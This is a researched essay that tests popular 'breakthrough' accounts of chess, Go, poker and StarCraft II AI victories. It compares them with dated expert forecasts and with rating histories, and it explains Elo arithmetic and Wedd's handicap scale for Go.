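# Game AI breakthroughs in hindsight: the stories, the forecasts and the measured ratings

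## The four matches and the stories told about them

Programmers have used games to test artificial intelligence since the middle of the twentieth century. The IBM engineer Alex Bernstein wrote the first complete chess program in 1957, according to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of its chess machine. Some of the best-known results since then have come from chess, Go, poker and the video game StarCraft II, in each of which a machine beat players at or near the top. People often retell these results as leaps that came years before experts thought them possible. A *breakthrough story* is an account, told after the event, that presents such a result as sudden and unexpected. Dated predictions and records of playing strength survive for all four games, so the stories can be checked against them.

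### The matches

| Date | Game | System and maker | Opponent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue (IBM) | Garry Kasparov, reigning world champion | 3.5–2.5 |
| October 2015 | Go | AlphaGo (Google DeepMind) | Fan Hui, European champion | 5–0 |
| March 2016 | Go | AlphaGo (Google DeepMind) | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles | 4–1 |
| January 2017 | Poker (heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em) | Libratus (Carnegie Mellon University) | Four specialist professionals | $1,766,250 in chips ahead after 120,000 hands |
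| December 2018 | StarCraft II | AlphaStar (Google DeepMind) | Dario "TLO" Wünsch, then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz | 5–0 and 5–0 |

The 1997 chess match was a rematch, as Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996 after losing the first game. In the rematch, Kasparov won the first game, lost the second and drew the next three, which left the match tied. He resigned the last game after 19 moves on 11 May (HISTORY.com Editors, 2009, *Deep Blue defeats Garry Kasparov in chess match*). IBM calls the outcome "a resounding victory", which overstates Deep Blue's one-point win.

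In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Fan Hui, who held the rank of professional 2 dan on a scale that runs up to 9, played ten games against AlphaGo in October 2015. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, lists five formal games and five informal ones with much less thinking time. AlphaGo won all five formal games and three of the informal ones, for an overall record of 8–2. The two sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count, and people remember the score as 5–0.

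Five months later AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul for a prize of $1 million. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis (2016) reported in his game-by-game account, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, that AlphaGo won the first three games and lost the fourth after a brilliant 78th move by Lee. AlphaGo won the fifth, which commentators thought was close until the end.

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is a form of poker for two players, who can't see each other's cards and may bet any amount up to all their chips. Dong Kim, Jimmy Chou, Daniel McAulay and Jason Les each played Libratus over 20 days. They lost an average of about $14.70 in chips per hand. The chips were not real money, but the four shared a $200,000 purse. The match had to be long because luck matters a great deal over a few hands. Libratus's developers, Tuomas Sandholm and the doctoral student Noam Brown, judged the margin statistically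 significant, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

StarCraft II is a real-time war game. Each player commands one of three "races", gathers resources, builds an army and sees only part of the map. Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019) describes two matches, against TLO and MaNa, played on a single map with both sides using the Protoss race. TLO normally played a different race, Zerg. MaNa, who lost on 19 December 2018, was among the ten strongest Protoss players. In both matches AlphaStar received data on every visible unit at once, whereas a person has to move a camera around the map. MaNa later beat a prototype that had to move the camera and had trained for only seven days.

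### How the machines played

Much of what follows depends on three technical ideas. *Tree search* means working through possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those and so on, then choosing the move that leads to the best outcomes found. A *neural network* is a large mathematical function. A computer adjusts the numbers inside it, example by example, until its outputs are close to the desired ones. In *self-play*, a program plays against copies or earlier versions of itself and adjusts its play towards whatever won.

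No program can search chess or Go to the end. Silver and colleagues estimate that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and games of about 80 moves, while Go has about 250 legal moves per position and games of about 150 moves. A program therefore has to stop searching after some number of moves and estimate who is ahead, and it helps to ignore most of the legal moves. Deep Blue relied mainly on speed. It examined 200 million positions per second and scored them with a formula its designers wrote by hand.

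AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue and used neural networks to choose them. Its designers first trained a "policy network" to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server. They then improved that network through self-play and used new self-play games to train a "value network", which estimates the winner from a given position. During a match, the tree search used the policy network's predictions to decide which moves to explore. It evaluated the resulting positions partly with the value network and partly by playing the game out to the end with simpler, faster rules for choosing moves.

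AlphaStar's designers also started from human games and continued with self-play, in a "league" of many competing versions. Libratus had a different design, which Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. One algorithm computed a "blueprint" for the overall strategy, and another filled in the details. A supercomputer calculated the final stages of each hand during play. Each night it also fixed the three most important weaknesses the professionals had found that day.

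Most of these methods had been around for some time. IBM researchers combined a neural network with self-play in the backgammon program TD-Gammon in 1992, and the best Go programs before AlphaGo already used a form of tree search. An old idea can suddenly start to work, so we can't judge from the age of the methods whether the results were a leap.

### How people tell the results today

The fullest recent retelling appeared on 10 March 2026, for the tenth anniversary of the Seoul match. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, places AlphaGo's victory "a decade before many experts thought possible" and treats it as the beginning of the modern era of AI. Google DeepMind's undated project page, *AlphaGo*, makes the stronger claim "a decade before experts thought possible", which appears to cover experts in general. Further down, Google DeepMind calls the win over Lee "a decade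 ahead of its time". That phrase doesn't refer to anyone's prediction, and readers could easily take it to mean how fast the technology had been moving.

The claim that AlphaGo came a decade early predates the match with Lee. In January 2016, when Fan Hui was the only professional AlphaGo had beaten, a paper by Silver and colleagues described a computer's win over a professional on the full-sized board as "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". In March, Hassabis ended the account of the Seoul match by calling it a milestone "a decade earlier than many predicted". The same figure was therefore applied first to beating a professional of any strength and then, seven weeks later, to beating one of the best players in the world. The second is considerably harder, so forecasters would presumably have given it a later date.

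Lee has since repeated the figure too. In Lee (2024), *8 years later*, Lee recalls expecting "an easy victory" and learning "later" that scientists had predicted another decade. Lee's own expectation was about one match, against an opponent Lee had underestimated. The scientists' prediction reached Lee second-hand, without a name or date. Hassabis's two accounts and the project page don't name a forecaster either, but the 2016 paper cites earlier publications for the claim. Those publications would need to be checked to establish whether experts really said "a decade", and about what.

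The stories about the other games put less weight on predictions. IBM describes Deep Blue's win as "an inflection point in computing" and quotes Kasparov saying that the machine was "far stronger than anybody expected". After the poker match, Sandholm said that the best AI's strategic reasoning with hidden information "has now surpassed that of the best humans". The poker story also includes surprise, though it is milder. CNN (2017) reported that the margin surprised even the researchers. Sandholm had thought Libratus had a decent chance but was "definitely not a shoo-in".

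Google DeepMind revised its own account of StarCraft II within a year. In January 2019 it wrote that no earlier system had "come anywhere close" to the skill of professionals, and that the December matches took place under professional conditions without game restrictions. A second post in October, *AlphaStar* (2019), describes the January system as "a preliminary version". The newer version used a camera, had stricter limits on how often it could act, and could play all three races. It ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official game server. This very strong result is a different achievement from beating two professionals 5–0, but a reader who remembers only "AlphaStar mastered StarCraft" will probably merge the two.

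### Three claims in one story

A breakthrough story usually combines three claims that each need their own evidence: that experts did not expect the result, that performance departed from its earlier trend, and that machines went quickly from below human level to above it.

The best evidence of what people expected is the *contemporaneous forecast*, a dated prediction about the same event made before the result was known. Kasparov's remark doesn't qualify, because he made it after losing. It is decent evidence of how the loss felt to the person best placed to judge the machine's play, but weak evidence of what computer scientists had predicted.

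We need a *rating trajectory* to decide whether performance left its trend, since forecasts are little help. The trajectory plots the strength of the best available system against time on one scale. If a new system arrives ahead of the earlier trend, its lead is a *discontinuity*, which can be measured in years of progress at the previous rate. A celebrated match gives only one point on this plot. We can judge how high that point is from the loser's reputation, but we need the earlier points to know whether it is above the trend.

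Judging how quickly machines passed human level requires putting human players on the same scale and deciding which humans count. The result depends heavily on the starting point. Google DeepMind says that Go programs before AlphaGo "only achieved the level of human amateurs", while Silver and colleagues credited the best of them with "strong amateur play". Amateurs range from beginners to people who could challenge a professional. The end point is also uncertain. After losing 4–1, Lee said that AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans", as Janjevic (2016) reported in *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*. TLO said of the later AlphaStar that "it doesn't feel superhuman".

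Any of the three claims can be true while the others are false. Steady progress can surprise people who weren't following it. A real jump may surprise few specialists if they know a rich company has just started working on the problem. And a program can overtake the best humans within a few years while progress continues at the same pace.

### The Elo rating

The usual scale for such comparisons is the *Elo rating*, named after the Hungarian-American physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. It is a number computed from game results, such that the difference between two players' ratings gives the score to expect between them:

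E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and E is the player's expected score per game, with a win counting as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.50. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. An expected score of 0.64 does not necessarily mean 64 wins in 100 games, because 28 wins and 72 draws give the same total score.

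The international chess federation uses a printed table, which appears in its current rating regulations, FIDE (2023). The table agrees with the formula at 100 and 200 points but gives 0.92 at 400, a difference too small to affect anything here. An older FIDE handbook page, *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the formula as "a close approximation" to the official tables.

The formula can also be inverted to turn a score into a rating gap: d = 400 × log₁₀(E/(1 − E)). Adding that gap to the opponent's rating gives an estimate of the machine's strength. Deep Blue's 3.5 points out of 6 correspond to a lead of about 58 points over Kasparov, and AlphaGo's 4 out of 5 to a lead of about 240 over Lee. These figures are very rough because the matches were so short. If Lee had won one more game, the estimate would have fallen from 240 points to 70. AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui gives no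 finite estimate, since the formula never reaches an expected score of 1. Including the informal games makes the score 8 out of 10, which again gives a lead of about 240 points, but Fan Hui was a much weaker player than Lee, so the same lead implies a lower rating for AlphaGo.

Ratings are also meaningful only within the group of players whose results produced them, so a rating of 2,800 in chess can't be compared with one of 2,800 in Go. Programs rated on games against each other can't be compared with people until some of those programs have played people. StarCraft II's online ladder ranks players by a similar number, the *matchmaking rating* (MMR). Poker researchers generally report average winnings per hand instead.

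Suppose the best program in some game gains exactly 100 rating points every year and is 300 points below the world champion today. It can expect to score about 15% against the champion this year, 50% in three years and 85% in six. Someone who saw only a match this year and another six years later would see the champion win easily and then lose badly, even though the program's rating had risen at a constant rate.

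## What experts predicted before each match

People usually reconstruct what experts thought after they know the result of a match. The few dated predictions that survive for the four games span almost sixty years. Some put the machine's victory decades too late, one put it thirty years too early, and a couple were right.

### How to audit a forecast

A contemporaneous forecast must be dated, made before the result and about the same event. We also have to keep its hedges, because "maybe ten years" and "at least ten years" are different predictions.

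The error is the predicted date minus the date of the event. A forecast was "too late" if the event came before the predicted date and "too early" if the event came after it. Some forecasts give a deadline instead, such as "within ten years", and are right if the event happens at any time before it. Others give a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, so about half of a good forecaster's medians should turn out too late.

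Scoring a forecast only on whether an event happened by a deadline can make a good forecast look bad. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an event expected by 7 July that happens on 14 July. A yes-or-no score counts the forecast as a failure, although it was only a week out. Measuring the error in years avoids this problem.

### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that a computer would surpass people at chess in ten years. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, recalls the prediction in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) and says the project took four times as long as Simon expected. If Simon's forecast is taken as the expert view, Deep Blue's win came thirty years late.

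David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, was more cautious. In 1968 he bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie £500, more than half a year's salary, that he wouldn't lose a match to a computer within ten years. He won that bet and a second, with Dan McCracken, covering five more years, as he recounts in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*. The bets were about Levy himself, who was much weaker than a world champion, so we can't score them against 1997. But the first bet does show that two leading researchers were too optimistic about how soon a computer would beat a national champion.

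Some time after the second bet, Levy published an article called "When will brute force programs beat Kasparov?" "Brute force" means examining enormous numbers of positions instead of selecting a few promising ones. He correctly predicted that a program would first win a match against a reigning world champion in 1997. Levy doesn't date the article, but Kasparov became champion in 1985, so he probably wrote it around then, roughly a decade ahead. We should be a little careful with this evidence because Levy was describing his own successes in 2016, and people tend to recall the predictions that came true. But anyone can look up the article by its title, and Levy also admits to a large failure in the 2016 piece.

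### Go

Two months after Deep Blue's victory, The New York Times proposed Go as the next challenge for computers and printed the remark that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and maybe longer. The blog post *Notch one more for computers* quotes the line without naming a speaker. Taken literally, the forecast was at least 81 years too late, but a hedged, unattributed newspaper remark is poor evidence of what Go programmers believed.

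*Notch one more for computers* (2014) itself makes the opposite mistake by claiming that computers had already overtaken people at Go. The claim followed a win in March 2013 by the program Crazy Stone over Yoshio Ishida, a five-time Japanese champion. Crazy Stone started with four *handicap stones*, extra stones given to the weaker player according to the gap in strength. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) took the four-stone win over a top professional as a sign that Crazy Stone played like "a very strong amateur".

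Hsu made the most accurate forecast about Go. In October 2007 he wrote that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years", and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about eight and a half years later. Hsu based his estimate on multiplying three expected gains in speed. He thought a single new chip could search more than 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue. Combining 480 of these chips would give at least another factor of 100, and ten more years of progress in chip-making would give a third factor of 100. The resulting machine would be a million times as fast as Deep Blue, which he calculated was enough to search Go as thoroughly as Deep Blue had searched chess.

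AlphaGo won by combining neural networks with *Monte Carlo tree search*, not by speed. In its basic form, this search judges a position by playing many random games from it to the end. Hsu had speculated that Monte Carlo methods wouldn't play a significant role in beating the best players, so he got the date right largely for the wrong reasons and shouldn't get too much credit for foresight. He also had a stake in his own idea, since he was organising a student project at Microsoft Research Asia to test it. He wrote that whether such efforts would produce a champion within a decade "remains to be seen", though he wouldn't bet against it.

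The claim that AlphaGo came a decade early rests mostly on statements from 2014. The best known is by Rémi Coulom, the programmer of Crazy Stone. After a match, the journalist Alan Levinovitz, writing for WIRED, asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he answered. "But I do not like to make predictions." The blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014) reproduces the passage, in which Levinovitz calls the caveat wise and notes that Hsu had said much the same in 2007. Levinovitz seems to have meant Hsu's forecast as a cautionary example, but it still had three years to run in 2014 and it came true.

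Coulom had reluctantly said "maybe" ten years, and Levinovitz added the opinion that even this "may prove too optimistic". Big Think then summarised Levinovitz's article as "Experts predict that computer dominance in Go remains at least 10 years out", which presented one programmer's tentative guess as a minimum on which experts in general agreed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar figure in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but extrapolated it from past progress. Go programs had been improving by about one dan (one grade on the amateur scale) per year. Bostrom wrote that if this continued, they "might beat the human world champion in about a decade". Because this estimate assumes a constant rate, it is better evidence of the trend in 2014 than of what Bostrom expected.

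In July 2014, the specialists Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto wrote that progress on the full Go board had slowed over the previous few years, but that with continued refinement programs would "eventually" play as well as human grand masters. They didn't give a date. Their own program, Fuego, had beaten the top professional Chou Chun-hsun without a handicap in 2009, though only on a 9-by-9 board.

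Levy was the most pessimistic of the named forecasters. He correctly predicted that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994, then told "anyone who would listen" that programs would not reach world-champion level until about 2035. He reasoned that strong Go players often can't explain why one position is better than another, so programmers would have nothing to put into their programs. AlphaGo's designers avoided this problem by training networks on moves rather than explanations. In February 2016, a month before the match with Lee, Levy wrote "I was wrong" and said he had failed to allow for Demis Hassabis deciding to work on Go.

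Readers of *The Mystery of Go* left informal forecasts in May 2014. One asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards such as wins), but predicted that this "would not achieve state-of-the-art results". AlphaGo's designers later did something close to this. Another reader thought ten more years should be enough, but found it hard to say because Go research had such a small budget.

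### Poker and StarCraft

The main evidence for poker and StarCraft II is a survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Each respondent saw only a few of the 32 "milestones", so only 37 people answered the poker question and 24 the StarCraft question. Many of these machine-learning researchers may have known little about either game.

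The research group AI Impacts ran the survey with academic colleagues and published the questions in full. Its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) counted a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Some respondents gave the number of years until the chance of a task being feasible reached 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported when the average reached 50%.

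The experts' combined median forecast was that AI would play poker "well enough to win the World Series of Poker" in 3.6 years, or about the start of 2020. Their median forecast for AI to beat the best human StarCraft players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen", was six years, or mid-2022.

Libratus won in January 2017, three years before the survey's median forecast for poker, but it faced one opponent at a time, while the World Series is a tournament with many players. In 2019 another system beat elite professionals, and *atari early*, a later post by AI Impacts, compares that result with the survey's forecast. A commenter on the post pointed out that luck matters a lot in the World Series, and said they would win it some of the time but would have almost no chance in the kind of match that researchers use to test poker programs. The commenter added that the programs,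 unlike a professional, don't adjust their play to take extra money from weak opponents. "Well enough to win" is vague enough that we could date the milestone to 2017, 2019 or some later year.

The StarCraft wording is stricter, and AlphaStar's matches in December 2018 didn't meet it. AlphaStar didn't play from a video of the screen, and neither TLO nor MaNa was the best player in the world. The October 2019 version ranked high on the ladder, but that doesn't show it could win half its games against the very best players. In *atari early*, AI Impacts judged the milestone close, but not "exactly resolved as stated".

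The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage forecast an easier milestone, giving a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. AlphaStar did this in December, but Google DeepMind didn't publish the result until January 2019, so anyone scoring the forecast on New Year's Day would have marked it wrong. Brundage was slightly too early in giving a 60% chance that a program using deep learning (neural networks with many layers) would finish in the top three of an annual StarCraft tournament for AI programs, as the best one came fourth.

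Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, assessed the survey's forecasts for all kinds of task as of March 2023. By Levermore's count, the surveyed researchers had expected nine milestones by then, and ten had happened. Their *Brier score* was 0.21. This score is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Multiplying all the predicted times to the milestones by 1.5 would have worsened the researchers' score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29.

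The respondents were only modestly better than someone who always said 50%, but they didn't consistently underestimate or overestimate the pace of progress. Levermore describes the judgements behind the score as somewhat subjective. Two days after publication, for example, Levermore changed the verdicts on StarCraft and one other milestone, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

### The errors compared

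The table scores each forecast against the celebrated match that best fits its wording.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event predicted | Predicted date | Match used | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | Computer surpasses people at chess | 1967 | May 1997 | 30 years too early |
| David Levy | Probably mid-1980s | Program beats reigning world chess champion | 1997 | May 1997 | None |
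| Unnamed, in The New York Times | 1997 | Computer beats humans at Go | 2097 or later | March 2016 | At least 81 years too late |
| David Levy | From the mid-1990s | World-champion level at Go | About 2035 | March 2016 | About 19 years too late |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | October 2007 | World-champion-level Go machine | By October 2017 | March 2016 | None (met the deadline) |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | Go program wins without a handicap | "Maybe" 2024 | October 2015 | About 8½ years too late |
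| Nick Bostrom | 2014 | Program beats world Go champion, if the trend continues | About 2024 | March 2016 | About 8 years too late |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | July 2014 | Programs match Go grand masters | "Eventually" | March 2016 | Can't be measured |
| Surveyed researchers (median) | Mid-2016 | AI able to win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | January 2017 | About 3 years too late, if Libratus counts |
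| Surveyed researchers (median) | Mid-2016 | AI equals the best StarCraft II players, from video | Mid-2022 | December 2018 | About 3½ years too late, if AlphaStar counts |

The size of these errors depends on what we count. Lee was one of the best players in the world, but AlphaGo also beat the champion Ke Jie in 2017, and counting that match instead would reduce Levy's and Bostrom's errors by about a year. The survey's poker forecast was almost exactly right if we count the 2019 result instead of Libratus. The last two rows also compare the date a task becomes feasible with the date it was demonstrated. A task can become feasible before anyone does it, so the true errors could be larger.

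These forecasts aren't a representative sample, because they survive only where a journalist asked for them or the forecaster liked making predictions in public. Even so, they don't show that experts always underestimated machines. The chess forecasts were either correct or predicted machine wins too early, and nearly all the large underestimates were about Go.

### Where "experts said 2027" went wrong

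In a popular version of the Go story, AI experts predicted in 2015 that machines wouldn't beat people at Go until 2027. This would be strong evidence if it were true, because it appears to come from a survey of hundreds of researchers by Grace and colleagues. The survey paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, was 16th on Altmetric's list of the most discussed articles of 2017, and the BBC, Newsweek, New Scientist and The Economist all reported on it.

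The researchers answered the survey in May and June 2016, not in 2015, which is when they presented the conference papers that qualified them for it. The first replies came seven weeks after Lee's last game. The researchers already knew by then that a computer had beaten a top professional, so none of them could have been predicting whether it would happen.

The forecast was also for a different event from AlphaGo's victory. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would defeat the best Go players while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played", a milestone they list as "Go (same training as human)". For comparison, they told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life. AI would therefore have to match AlphaGo's achievement with about one two-thousandth of the practice. The question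 takes AlphaGo's victory as its starting point and concerns how efficiently a program learns.

The 2027 date reported in the press doesn't match the survey result either. The combined median of the 42 people who answered was 17.6 years, which gives a date of about 2034. The paper's abstract does mention 2027, but as the date for AI driving a truck. The press may have taken it from there, or misread a chart.

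The 2034 figure depends heavily on how the question was asked. Respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities had a median of 8.5 years for an even chance, which is late 2024. Those who gave probabilities for fixed years put the chance at 10% within ten years, 25% within twenty and 60% within fifty. A straight line between the last two points puts an even chance in the late 2050s, more than thirty years later than the first group's median. Zhang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in a 2019 survey of researchers about human-level AI, where those who gave years for fixed probabilities had timelines 57% shorter than the other group.

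Once we correct the date, the event and the number, the survey provides no evidence about whether AlphaGo surprised experts. Its poker and StarCraft questions are more useful because respondents answered them before the matches.

### How the Fan Hui result changed expectations

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, but Google DeepMind didn't announce it until 27 January 2016. On 22 December 2015, Adrian (2015), a user of the forecasting site Metaculus, had asked whether an AI program would beat a professional Go player during 2016. Before the announcement, forecasters put the chance at roughly 20%. When the question closed on 1 March, the combined forecast of its 131 participants was 90%. The games against Fan Hui didn't settle the question because they took place in 2015, but the announcement showed that AlphaGo could beat a professional and that a match with Lee was coming.

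The jump from 20% to 90% shows that forecasters learned a lot from the announcement. But the earlier figure was already much more optimistic than "a decade away". A 20% chance each year adds up to about even odds after three years, while reaching even odds in ten years would take a yearly chance of only about 7%. Many of these forecasters were presumably amateurs, and by late 2015 they could have known that Google and Facebook were investing in Go. Their earlier estimate suggests that people following the subject had already shortened their timelines before they heard about Fan Hui.

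Expectations for the Seoul match were less certain. Just before the first game, forecasters on Metaculus gave AlphaGo a 64% chance of beating Lee, and those on another site, Good Judgment Open, gave it 65%. Both figures had been fairly steady since early February. A visible minority on Metaculus said 20%, but more than four-fifths of forecasters there said more.

In *Human vs Machine*, published in CNRS News the week the match began, the French researchers Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud noted that Fan Hui ranked only between 600th and 700th in the world. Experts who had studied the October games thought that Fan Hui had led for much of that match and that Lee would have won comfortably. Google DeepMind's engineers agreed that the October version would have lost to Lee, but said that the current one was much stronger. Only DeepMind could test that claim, so Cauwet and Teytaud concluded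 that the engineers' optimism might be justified.

Lee had expected to win easily, so the result surprised him more than it did the forecasters. Most of their surprise had come six weeks earlier, when they learned that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, a much weaker professional.

### How well "a decade early" holds up

The claim has some support, but how much depends on which event we mean. For a win over any professional on the full board without a handicap, the best evidence is Coulom's "maybe ten years". Cauwet and Teytaud back this up, writing that the AI world hadn't expected the progress shown against Fan Hui "for another ten years or so". They wrote this a few weeks after the news, so it isn't a forecast made beforehand, but they were specialists describing their own field. The belief was probably common among people who worked on Go programs.

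The evidence is thinner for forecasts of a win over one of the world's best players. Bostrom's decade was conditional on a trend, Levy's date was about 19 years out, and Hsu's deadline was correct. "Many experts" may have predicted another decade, but only two named people in the dated record gave roughly that figure, and both hedged. The stronger wording, "at least a decade", matches Big Think's paraphrase better than anything Coulom or Bostrom wrote. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still reports that experts expected grandmaster-level Go to be "at least ten years away".

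The record supports only the narrower claim that in 2014 the programmer of one of the strongest Go programs guessed that a win without a handicap was maybe ten years off. The win came within two years, in late 2015 or early 2016, so it was about eight years early, not ten.

We also can't tell whether Coulom misjudged the difficulty of Go or the effort people would put into it. Levinovitz asked when a machine *would* win, which depends partly on who decides to pay for the attempt. Levy said his mistake was leaving this out, and the reader who mentioned the small budget for Go research had seen the problem in advance. AI Impacts avoided it in the 2016 survey by telling respondents to assume that a well-resourced lab had chosen to try. Coulom may have been right that programs would need another ten years at the level of effort he saw in 2014.

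## How to build a rating history and measure a jump

Bostrom's estimate for Go assumed that programs would keep improving by about one dan a year. To check whether AlphaGo exceeded that pace, a researcher has to piece together a rating history of earlier programs from scattered results, and the choices made along the way can create a false jump or hide a real one.

### Choosing the series

Progress in most technologies can be measured in many ways. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of cotton gins, for which one could plot the cotton cleaned per minute in a laboratory, the cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost or the number of injuries. Games are simpler because the aim is to win, but one must still choose which programs, computers and opponents to include.

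Breakthrough stories are about the best system of the day, so a check on them should follow the best system too. Its record should never fall, because last year's program can still play, but published ratings do fall. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) compared several lists of chess programs and found one on which all the leading programs lost about 200 points at the start of 2012. The programs hadn't become worse, so the list's maintainers had presumably changed their method. AI Impacts avoids such falls by plotting the best performance known at each date. If it knows only that an improvement came between 2010 and 2015, it dates the improvement to 2015.

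Holding the hardware constant shows how much the programming has improved, while letting it vary shows the strongest play anyone could achieve at the time. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) plays programs against each other on standard computers. Its rating list is the series people most often use to judge Deep Blue's result, the most famous in computer chess, but it excludes Deep Blue because that machine ran on specially built chips.

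Programs can easily play each other thousands of times, so we can measure the gaps between their ratings quite precisely, but they play people much less often.

Anyone who borrows a finished series should also check where it came from. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) joins figures from two sources into one series running from 1985 to 2023. The figures up to 2019 come from Chess.com, which relied mainly on SSDF data, and some of them were copied by hand from a video. The later figures come directly from SSDF.

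### Tying the machines to human players

Adding 300 points to every program's rating on a list wouldn't change any prediction about games between the programs, so the list's overall level has to come from games against people.

SSDF repeatedly had to lower the overall level of its ratings. The Chessprogramming wiki records six reductions between 1985 and 1989, totalling 180 to 185 points. It records another of 100 points in 2000, made because the top programs' ratings were too high compared with people's. Grace estimated that the best rating on the list rose by about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007, so the 2000 correction equalled about two years of progress. Joining lists from before and after that correction without adjusting them would make chess programs appear to have suddenly got worse.

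The estimated date when machines overtook people also depends on the level of the list. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* uses SSDF ratings and puts the date at 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2,902 and the highest-rated person, Kasparov, was rated 2,851. If SSDF hadn't lowered its ratings in 2000, the date would have been roughly two years earlier. Deep Blue's win in 1997 doesn't settle the date because, as AI Impacts points out, a player can win one match without having the higher rating.

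### Wedd's scale for Go

Go players already have a way of comparing people of very different strengths, because the weaker player can take handicap stones. Nick Wedd, who kept a list of public matches between people and Go programs, used these handicaps to put the results on one scale. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* sets out the rules:

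- A difference of one stone means the same at every level of play.
- One amateur grade is worth one stone. The amateur grades run up through the kyu ranks to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upwards.
- One professional grade is worth a third of a stone.
- A professional 1 dan equals an amateur of 6⅓ dan, which makes a professional 9 dan equal to an amateur 9 dan.
- A handicap of n stones is worth n − ½ stones.

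The half stone in the last rule presumably allows for White moving first once the handicap stones are on the board. To place a game on the scale, we subtract the value of the handicap the person gave from their grade. The table applies the rules to a few players and handicaps, counting 1 dan as 1, 1 kyu as 0 and 2 kyu as −1.

| Human player | Calculation | Level on the amateur scale |
|---|---|---|
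| Professional 9 dan (Lee Sedol) | 6⅓ + 8 × ⅓ | 9 dan |
| Professional 2 dan (Fan Hui) | 6⅓ + ⅓ | 6⅔ dan |
| Professional 9 dan giving 4 stones | 9 − 3½ | 5½ dan |
| Amateur 6 dan giving 11 stones | 6 − 10½ = −4½ | Between 5 and 6 kyu |

The last row comes from Wedd's own example. At the end of 1997, three young Taiwanese trainee professionals each gave an 11-stone handicap to HandTalk, then the leading program. HandTalk won two of the three games. Wedd counted the players as amateur 6 dans and put the level of these games at 6 kyu, apparently without using the half-stone rule.

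A single game can't show exactly how strong a program is, so Wedd draws ranges instead of points. When a program wins, he shades strengths more than one stone below the level of the game as slightly improbable, and when it loses, he shades strengths more than one stone above it. HandTalk's two wins make a strength below 7 kyu look unlikely, and its loss does the same for anything above 5 kyu. The shading builds up as games accumulate, and the program's likely strength is in the gap that remains.

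Wedd includes a game only if a leading program played it in public on a full-sized board, against someone with a known rating, with a known handicap of fewer than 18 stones. He warns of "many weaknesses" in the data. The programs ran on anything from two-core laptops to the 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips he lists for AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui, though his separate list of matches gives 48 graphics chips for that match. The human ratings come from various national and online systems that differ considerably, and he treats nearly all of them alike. The "leading" programs may also have been a grade or so weaker than the strongest of their day. If so, the earlier trend would look too low, which could affect the size of a measured jump.

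A further problem is that people can learn to beat a particular program. Wedd estimates, on his list of matches at computer-go.info, that practice against one program can improve a person's results by nine stones or more. In 1995 two of three trainees lost to HandTalk after giving it 13 stones, which puts the games at about 7½ kyu. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur 5 kyu who had studied HandTalk's weaknesses over many games, gave it 20 stones and won. By Wedd's rules that game was at about 24½ kyu, 17 stones weaker than the 1995 result. Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but Wedd thinks the practice mattered more. He considers the problem less serious from 2008, when all the leading programs used Monte Carlo methods, because their random element makes it hard to provoke the same blunder twice.

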